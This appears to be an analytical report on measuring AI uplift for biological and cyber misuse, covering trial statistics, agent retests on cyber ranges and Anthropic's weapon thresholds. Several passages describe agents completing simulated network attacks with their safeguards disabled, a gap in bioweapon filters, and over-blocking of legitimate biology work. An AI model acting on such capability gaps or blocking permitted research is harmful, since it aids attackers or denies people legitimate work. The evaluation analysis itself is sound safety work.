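Interim looks work best when people take part one after another. Each participant in RAND's trial needed only eight hours, and the trial ran from September to January, so a planned interim look could have spared some people from taking part. Active Site assigned all 153 participants at once, and they all worked during the same eight weeks. By the time there were enough results for a useful comparison, everyone had spent weeks in the laboratory.

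### Combining trials

If one trial is too small, several together may be large enough. The usual method is to average their estimates and give more weight to the more precise ones:

combined estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) ÷ sum of weights

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

The standard error of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ √(sum of weights). For example, three trials might each find a gain of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 6. None is significant alone, because 8 ÷ 6 is 1.33 and a one-sided 5% test requires 1.645. The combined gain is also 8 points, but its standard error is only 3.5, which raises the ratio to 2.3. Three trials that each report no significant uplift can therefore provide fairly good evidence, when combined, that AI helps.

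Researchers should combine the differences found within each trial, not add up everyone's results as if they came from one large trial. Suppose one trial uses an easy task that 60% of people complete and another uses a hard task that 10% complete, with AI making no difference to either. If the easy task is tried by 100 people with AI and 20 without, and the hard task by 20 with AI and 100 without, adding up the results gives success rates of 52% with AI and 18% without. The apparent uplift comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

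Taking a simple average also means assuming that every trial measures the same uplift. Uplift probably varies with the model, the task and the participants, which adds uncertainty that larger trials cannot remove. If the true gain had a standard deviation of 8 points across the three example trials, the standard error of their average would be 5.8 points and the result would no longer be significant. Three trials are too few to estimate that variation well.

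Leaving out unpublished trials can bias the average effect in either direction. Naqvi and colleagues warn that published effects tend to be too large, because small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. For harmful tasks, security concerns may keep the most alarming results private, which would make the published average too low.

Combining trials can also help compare models that nobody tested side by side. If one trial compares an older model with the internet and a later trial compares a newer model with the internet, the difference between the two uplift figures estimates how much the newer model adds. But the errors from both trials add up, and both trials need similar participants and tasks. In the hypothetical example with success rates of 40%, 32% and 20%, the indirect comparison would take about 1,040 people in each of four groups, or more than 4,000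 in total, while a direct comparison would take 1,230 in total.

Paskov and colleagues list standard task libraries and fixed model versions among possible remedies for problems in uplift research. Both would make trials easier to combine. Researchers who update the combined average after every new trial need stricter significance thresholds, as they would if they checked a single trial's results before it ended. Otherwise, they will eventually find a significant result by chance.

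### When the model changes

Results from uplift trials are harder to combine over time than an investment manager's returns. A manager who is skilled this year may still be skilled in ten years, so each year's return can add to the same record. Uplift researchers can test hundreds of people at once instead of waiting a year for each result, but they are measuring a particular AI model used by people with a particular level of experience, and both can change before the next trial.

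In RAND's cyber research, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the AI of April 2026 had put offensive cyber abilities within much wider reach than the models of 2025. Running a second trial with the newer systems and averaging its results with the first trial's would probably have overstated what the 2025 models could do for novices and understated what the 2026 systems could do.

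## How quickly a result goes out of date

The Active Site laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 and published its results in February 2026. Developers had launched four new frontier models before the participants finished, and by publication the results described AI that was at least six months old. A researcher who helped run the trial reports in an account for METR that it took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Weeks of practice and careful scoring make a trial informative, but they also delay its results.

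### Progress in software and in the laboratory

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. METR tracks this with *time horizons*, which use the word "horizon" in yet another sense. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At a constant rate:

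growth during a delay = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

Time horizons would grow by a factor of 3.2 over the six months between Active Site's last sessions and publication, and by a factor of 18 over the 15 months from August 2025 to November 2026.

Time horizons measure AI working alone on software, so neither figure shows how much better AI became at helping someone in a laboratory. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI on them. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. Cell culture technique can't be checked automatically, because the cells take days to grow.

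Users' ability to carry out advice also limits the gain. Suppose a novice gets correct advice from AI half the time and, with correct advice, completes a procedure 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 20%. Perfect advice would raise it to 40%, but further doublings of the time horizon would not raise it any more unless AI also started helping with the manual work.

The trend may not even apply to other work on computers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of research tasks their models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

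Doublings of the AI time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

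The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow.

### Why the novices failed at cloning

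How long a laboratory result lasts depends partly on why people failed at the task. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) rechecked 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned mistakes that newer models no longer make. For example, 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake in one 2023 test, but recent models rarely invent any.

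These findings concern the models' own behaviour, so the percentages do not apply to human trials. But the causes of failure in a human trial can also disappear at different rates. A better model may prevent failures caused by bad advice, while failures caused by a novice's poor technique will probably persist for longer.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked the laboratory notebooks from Active Site's cloning task and found that only 29 of the 60 people who had requested any materials reached the hands-on step with a workable choice. The task had seemed to show mostly the second kind because 44 of the 56 people originally counted as having requested the correct materials still failed. Counting only the 29 raises the success rate at this step from 21% to 41%. Of the other 31 people, 27 used the wrong materials and four used the right ones with the wrong method.

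Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, because people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 had made a workable choice and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task. The control arm's rate was 18%, so better advice on this one decision could have changed the result from no uplift to an uplift of about 1.75 times. If the 31 people who chose wrongly were half as good at the bench as the others, the AI group's rate would have been 24% and the uplift about 1.3 times.

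Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 avoid several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely, but they tested no new participants. Novices would still have to ask for the advice, believe it and follow it, and their conversations with a better model would differ from the recorded ones. The decision Rodriguez and colleagues examined can also be made entirely on a computer, which is why they expected AI to be especially useful there. AI's advice on that decision may improve more than its help with physical work.

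A repeat of the trial with newer models would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026.

### When AI does the work itself

Cyber results have aged faster. In RAND's human trial, people took advice from chatbots running AI models from August 2025. For the retest published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on two models available in April.

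The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones that almost nobody in the human trial had completed. The retest cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

The retest had no human participants to compare, and it used newer models that did the work instead of advising someone. The two results therefore don't show that uplift rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%. To separate the effects of the newer models and the changed role, researchers would need to test both the older and the newer models, each as a chatbot and as an agent.

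The retest does change what an uplift figure would measure. Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability *a*, whoever starts it, and that a share *s* of people can get the agent running. If everyone else does as well as the control arm, whose success rate is p₀, then:

average uplift = s × (a − p₀)

If an agent always succeeds, 60% of novices can run it and the control arm succeeds 2% of the time, the uplift is about 59 percentage points. Hacking skill no longer affects the result for novices who use the agent, so the uplift depends on whether people can install it, pay for it and get past its safeguards. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can help with it. Under the same assumptions, experts who succeed 60% of the time without AI would gain only 24 points, because they have less room to improve.

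Success per person becomes a less complete measure of harm as people move from chatbots to agents. Someone advised by a chatbot can work on one target at a time, while someone with several agents may be able to attack many at once. A trial that gives each participant a single target would not measure that difference.

In agent tests, earlier runs can contaminate later ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress. Unless researchers reset the target between runs, a later success is not an independent result, and its recorded time and cost understate what the model would have needed on its own.

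Harder tests have not stayed hard for long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

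| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Cost of a median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last "for a lot longer". The success rate went from zero to 100%, with no intermediate results to show that models were getting closer. It also cannot be used to distinguish the two Astra models, although GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times faster and cost about 60% less. The floor effect had given way to a *ceiling effect*, in which a test is too easy to show further improvement.

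These runs did not measure uplift either, because no person attempted the task with or without AI. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests show what the models could do alone in that setting, but an ordinary user attacking a real company would face safeguards and defenders.

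Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers would also have to specify which AI the defenders are allowed to use, because AI may be strengthening defence too. A result could then go out of date when either side gets a better model.

### Fixing the model version

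A trial's result is easier to interpret later if readers know exactly which system it tested. Recording the model's name is not enough, because the model can change. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the researcher's team was designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If participants start at different times, such a change could make those who start later look less capable.

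A model can also improve under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's company-network range in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the newer version would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time even if the two were equally capable. Even so, a reader who saw only the name could not tell that the results came from different versions.

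Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. They also wanted identifiers that cover the whole system, including its safety filters, and a secure way for researchers to access saved versions.

Saved versions would also help researchers separate the effect of a new model from changes in people and their other tools. One interviewee distinguished between how well people use a model at launch and how well they will use it a few years later, after more practice. Suppose that 16% of people complete a task with a model in 2026. In 2028, 22% of a similar group complete it with the same saved model, and 35% with a new one. The first six percentage points come from changes in people and their other tools, and the next 13 come from the new model. Without the old version, researchers would see only the total increase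 of 19 points.

### Trials every six months

METR proposes running detailed trials about twice a year at first and more often later, and running benchmarks on each new model in between. One trial could cover several models, which is more practical than a trial for every release. The trial results would show whether benchmark scores are a good guide to what people can do with AI.

Active Site's results came out about eight months after the trial began. If a new trial started every six months with the same delay, the latest published trial would always have started 8 to 14 months earlier. Starting one every three months would narrow that range to 8 to 11 months. Keeping the six-month interval but cutting the delay to four months would lower the range to 4 to 10 months, without any extra trials.

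According to METR, finding people who can run these trials, especially people with strong operational skills, is harder than funding the trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the Active Site trial's price, and would need eight people if each still took four people a year, although METR expects experience to shorten the work.

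METR also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model to use is easy once they have been recruited. Adding a model this way works if researchers want to measure how much people gain from the AI available at the time. To measure how much each model adds, they need a separate group for each one, and every group has to be large enough to give a useful answer.

Benchmarks run between trials could track changes in human uplift only if their scores rise along with it. Researchers would need several trials to establish that relationship, and it might no longer hold when people change how they use AI, for example by moving from chatbots to agents. A benchmark on which models already score close to the maximum would help little, because a new model could be much more useful without scoring noticeably higher.

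METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. METR also excludes cases where the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial.

When evidence is needed constantly, METR suggests a "continuous" trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants as new models appear. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a platform trial, to add new treatments to a trial already under way. An uplift trial like this should keep assigning some new recruits to the control group and compare each AI group mainly with control participants who joined during the same period. Several models can share a control group, so testing three models at once would take four groups instead of the six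 needed for three separate trials.

### Reusing an old control arm

Researchers could save even more by recruiting only an AI group and comparing it with the control group from an earlier trial. For Active Site's task, that would roughly halve the number of new participants.

An old control arm is useful as a baseline even without a formal comparison. METR says the Active Site trial helped establish how much novices can do in the laboratory, which had been a major point of disagreement. Treating those 76 people as the control arm for a new trial is riskier, because chance did not decide who joined the old group and who joined the new one. If the new AI group does better, the reason could be the AI or anything else that changed between the trials:

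measured difference = true difference + (control success rate now − control success rate then)

Suppose 6.6% of the old control arm succeeded, but 10% of a new one would succeed because online teaching material has improved. If 15% of the new AI arm succeeds, the true uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Comparing the new AI arm with the old control arm would give 8.4 points, or a ratio of about 2.3.

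Reusing an old control arm is valid only if a new one would perform about as well. The researchers would have to keep the same task, equipment, time limit, staff help and scoring rules, and recruit people with similar experience in the same way. The information available to the control arm should not have improved in any way that would affect performance. Publishing the first trial could improve that information if new participants can read how others succeeded. People may also have learned relevant skills from AI before joining, even if the researchers block it during the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought six months was enough for the world to change in meaningful ways.

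Even when these conditions hold, a trial that reuses an old control arm inherits its sampling error. Only five of Active Site's 76 control participants completed the core sequence. With unlimited new participants in the AI group, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 5.6 percentage points, because they would not make the estimate of the control group's success rate any more precise. If the control group did unusually badly by chance, every later trial that reuses it will overestimate uplift.

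A small new control arm can test whether conditions have changed, but it will detect only large differences. Among 30 people, researchers would expect two successes if the rate were still 6.6% and four if it had doubled, and chance could easily produce either number at either rate. An outcome that more people reach, such as success at cell culture, would give a better check, although a change in one task does not prove a change in the others. Researchers could then combine the old and new control groups, giving less weight to the old one if the two differ. They should choose the rule for combining them before seeing the results.

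Reusing an old control arm is safest when the gap between it and the new result is far larger than any plausible change in the control arm. In RAND's trial, almost nobody solved the harder challenges, while the agents later solved all of them. To erase that gap, people working without AI would have had to go from solving almost none of the challenges to solving almost all of them within months. A much smaller improvement would erase the gap in a laboratory trial that finds 15% success against an old rate of 6.6%.

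## From an uplift figure to a decision about risk

A developer that learns from a trial that AI doubles people's chance of success still doesn't know how much harm to expect. That also depends on how many people would try, how often they would try and how much damage a success would do:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

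An uplift trial mainly helps estimate the third term, and often for only part of a project. The table applies the same doubling to two hypothetical kinds of attack. For both kinds, a successful attack causes $1 million of damage.

| | Rare, difficult attack | Common, easier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 5,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 | 10 |
| Success without AI | 0.001% | 2% |
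| Success with AI | 0.002% | 4% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Extra successes per year | 0.0002 | 1,000 |
| Extra expected harm per year | $200 | $1 billion |

The damage term can reverse this conclusion. If the rare attack caused $1 trillion of damage instead of $1 million, the extra expected harm would be $200 million a year, even though AI would add only one success every 5,000 years on average. This is why developers worry about biological weapons despite very low success rates.

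AI can also change the other terms. If it doubles both the chance of success and the number of people who try, expected harm quadruples. A trial cannot detect the second effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

Evidence about the number of attempts has to come from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Such reports give a minimum for the number of attempts, since they include only those that one company noticed on its own models.

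Safeguards matter too. If they stop a share *b* of attackers from getting any benefit from the model, and everyone else gets the full benefit:

extra successes = actors × attempts per actor × (1 − b) × (p₁ − p₀)

If safeguards stop 90% of attackers, a model that raises attackers' success rate by 20 percentage points produces fewer extra successes than an unprotected model that raises it by five. But safeguards work only where developers apply them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an 11-month gap in the company's protection, from May 2025 to April 2026. For anyone who might have misused the contractor chats, *b* would have depended on the model's own refusals.

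### Cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the organisation SaferAI, tries to estimate all four terms. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It divides each attack into steps using a public catalogue of attackers' methods, then multiplies together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before.

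For each scenario, they first estimated the harm that attackers would cause with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each term would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain benchmark tasks. They distinguish three kinds of uplift. There is no simple formula for target uplift, which is AI's effect on attackers' ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. The other two are ratios:

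efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor without AI)

If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, triples the number of attempted attacks and leaves the damage from each successful attack unchanged, expected harm is 4.5 times as high. A trial that measured only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

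Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, then discussed their reasons and revised their figures. Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different experts to estimate values for all nine scenarios, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew thousands of values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

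In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce harm in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but their ranges were also narrower than those of the original experts, which lowered the averages. The apparent reduction may therefore come partly from the method.

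The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their other estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

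Better uplift trials would therefore improve the part of the calculation that these experts already agreed on most. They would do little to settle how many criminals would use AI or whom they would attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their models are more useful for finding where experts disagree and for checking whether a conclusion still holds under a different estimate.

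### Forecasts of a large outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the people who had predicted Active Site's results to estimate the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. This included accidents, such as a laboratory leak.

The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group completed the core tasks. It was 1.3% when they imagined that half of the participants succeeded.

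A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus went with a little more than a twofold increase in forecast risk. One way to interpret this is to suppose that a share *s* of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same:

new risk = old risk × (1 − s + s × uplift)

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% with a fivefold uplift implies that *s* is about one third. The 1.3% forecast, which assumes ten times as many successes as in the 5% case, implies 37%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and a median need not reflect any one person's views. But a share well below 100% makes sense, because the outbreak could also come from an accident or from experts, and a novice who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

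These forecasts are judgements about an event nobody has observed under the conditions described. A quarter of the forecasters gave the outbreak a probability of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave it 1% or more. Doubling the probability adds one chance in 20,000 at the lower figure and one in 100 at the higher, so two people could accept the same trial result and still disagree 200-fold about how much it matters.

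When the forecasters learned the real results, the median forecast of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again. Thirty left their forecasts unchanged, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The overall change was small compared with their initial disagreement.

### Anthropic's numerical limits in 2025

In the Claude Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable risk and an uplift of five times or more as significant additional risk. It attributed these limits to a "threat analysis" but did not set out the assumptions or calculations behind them.

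If AI affects only the chance of success, an uplift of 2.8 times adds 1.8 times the harm expected without AI, and an uplift of five times adds four times that harm. Either increase could be tolerable if the baseline harm were close to zero, so readers can't judge such limits without Anthropic's estimate of the starting risk.

The limits also assume that a higher score on a written plan corresponds to a higher chance of success in reality. Anthropic doubted this but used a similar limit for written plans anyway, to be cautious. This limit is cautious if much of the improvement on paper would disappear in practice, but not if small gains at many steps would compound into a much larger gain for the whole project.

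Anthropic distinguishes between *rule-out* tests, which can show that a model is below a level of concern, and *rule-in* tests, which can show that it has reached that level. For two long virology tasks that the model did alone, a score below 50% would rule out the concern, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would be inconclusive. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

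Other evidence was just as mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic would have found concerning. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte thought the model substantially increased the risk in some steps toward a weapon, but it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, its 2.53-fold uplift was just under the lower limit.

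Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards (ASL-3). Claude Sonnet 4, which had weaker results, kept the ordinary safeguards. The uplift figure contributed to the decision, but Anthropic did not use a formula to convert it into one. Anthropic later described biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

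### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it describes in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines them as follows:

- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
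- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapons must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

The baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it includes that year's chatbots. For CB-1, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. A developer could meet this standard with good safeguards and security even if the unprotected model gave people a large uplift. This standard is therefore closer to a limit on risk than the 2025 figures were, but it doesn't specify how strong the argument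 has to be.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It expects to meet the CB-1 standard continuously, but doesn't promise to follow all of its recommendations for the industry if competitors don't. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the CB-2 wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. The change could still affect decisions, because a model might help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

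Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 came close to describing that case. The company judged that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and about Mythos 5.1 in September, though it held the September judgment "with some uncertainty".

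Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not cross CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research scenarios, involving either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

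However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. These results are consistent with a model that speeds up research but lacks a specialist's judgement. The estimates of time saved are guesses, because Mowshowitz quotes no results from a group without AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind.

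Anthropic acts before a model crosses CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company introduced protections against both known and novel weapons with Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division for the newest model. Everyone can use Fable, the version with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

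OpenAI's "High" threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, resembles CB-1 and also has no numerical limit. Developers with similar thresholds may still rely on different evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's published evidence at the time therefore depended more than the others' on how AI performed alone.

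### What outside reviewers criticised

Ho and Berg objected that Anthropic had not explained its uplift limits or how it marked the plans in the 2025 trial. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. But stating the highest possible score would have revealed little, and without that number readers could not tell whether a fivefold uplift was possible.

They also noted that developers have a reason to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result means extra work and restrictions. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Opus 4. The evidence made it plausible that amateurs could build a biological weapon with AI but didn't show that they could, and the tests were too limited to rule it out.

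The outside review of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 decision also agreed with the conclusion but criticised the evidence. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some exercises and only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had outsiders check the chemical and biological assessment before release, although it had done so for other risks. They also thought that slow exercises marked by experts would become impractical as models improved, and that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

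More experts would make the estimates steadier but would not remove the conflict of interest. An outside assessor with access to the confidential results could address that conflict without publishing anything dangerous. Neither change would define "significantly more likely". SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity, where the relevant threshold was better defined.

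Anthropic also seems to have treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it applied the full set of safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold. In 2026, it was unsure about the higher threshold, CB-2, but still judged that its models were below it. The extra protections narrow the practical difference, but a clear rule for uncertain cases would make the decisions easier to check.

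### Weighing the two errors

A developer can make two mistakes. It can miss a real uplift and release a model with too little protection, or it can act on an uplift that does not exist and restrict a useful model for no reason. Suppose that *q* is the probability that the uplift is real, and that precautions would prevent the resulting harm. Precautions are worth taking when:

q > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

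If a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss costs $1 billion, precautions make sense whenever *q* is above about 9%. If a miss costs $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%.

The same costs should guide the choice of significance level. The table assumes a trial with 76 people per group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI. It also assumes that, before the trial, there is a 10% chance that AI doubles that rate and a 90% chance that it has no effect on it. The developer takes precautions only if the result is significant, and a false alarm costs $100 million.

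| Significance level (one-sided) | Chance of missing a real doubling | Expected cost of errors if a miss costs $1 billion | Expected cost of errors if a miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | $84 million | $9 million |
| 5% | 61% | $66 million | $11 million |
| 20% | 30% | $48 million | $21 million |
| 50% | 9% | $54 million | $46 million |

At the 5% level, for example, if a miss costs $1 billion, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × $100 million for false alarms plus 0.1 × 0.61 × $1 billion for misses, or about $66 million. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the 20% level has the lowest expected cost of the four. When the two errors cost the same, the 1% level has the lowest. The usual 5% level is a convention from research, where a false finding misleads other scientists, and that convention doesn't justify using it for a decision about safeguards.

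A larger trial reduces both errors. With 349 people per group, a test at the 5% level would miss a real doubling 10% of the time. If a miss costs $1 billion, the expected cost would fall to about $15 million, which is $33 million less than in the best row for the smaller trial. At the Active Site trial's cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $9 million.

The costs also determine where the burden of proof should lie. In the example, a non-significant result at the 5% level from the smaller trial lowers the probability of a real doubling from 10% to about 7%. That is low enough for an ordinary release if a miss costs $1 billion, but far too high if it costs $10 billion. When a miss would be that expensive, it makes more sense to presume that the model is dangerous and require evidence that its uplift is below a stated limit. Anthropic followed this reasoning in its precautionary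 decision for Opus 4, though it did not publish costs.

Placing the burden of proof on safety can hinder legitimate work, because most people who ask an AI system about biology are not planning an attack. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons, so legitimate researchers in those fields still face some restrictions.

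That episode also shows that a developer can relax a precaution that turns out to be too strict. But it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, or undo an attack. Decisions about risk should give more weight to mistakes that are hard to reverse, so precautions make sense at a lower probability of harm.

The two errors also harm different people. A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through lost customers and extra work, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. A company that counted only its own losses would demand too much evidence before acting, so regulators or outside reviewers should help set the values.

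Developers can also match the size of the precaution to the strength of the evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on whether AI has made particular bottlenecks easier to overcome. Suppose that a real uplift would lead to a $1 billion loss. If closer monitoring costs $10 million and would prevent half of that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real uplift is above 2%. If withholding the model costs $500 million and would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. A small trial with a worrying but uncertain result could therefore justify the monitoring while researchers recruit enough people for a larger trial.
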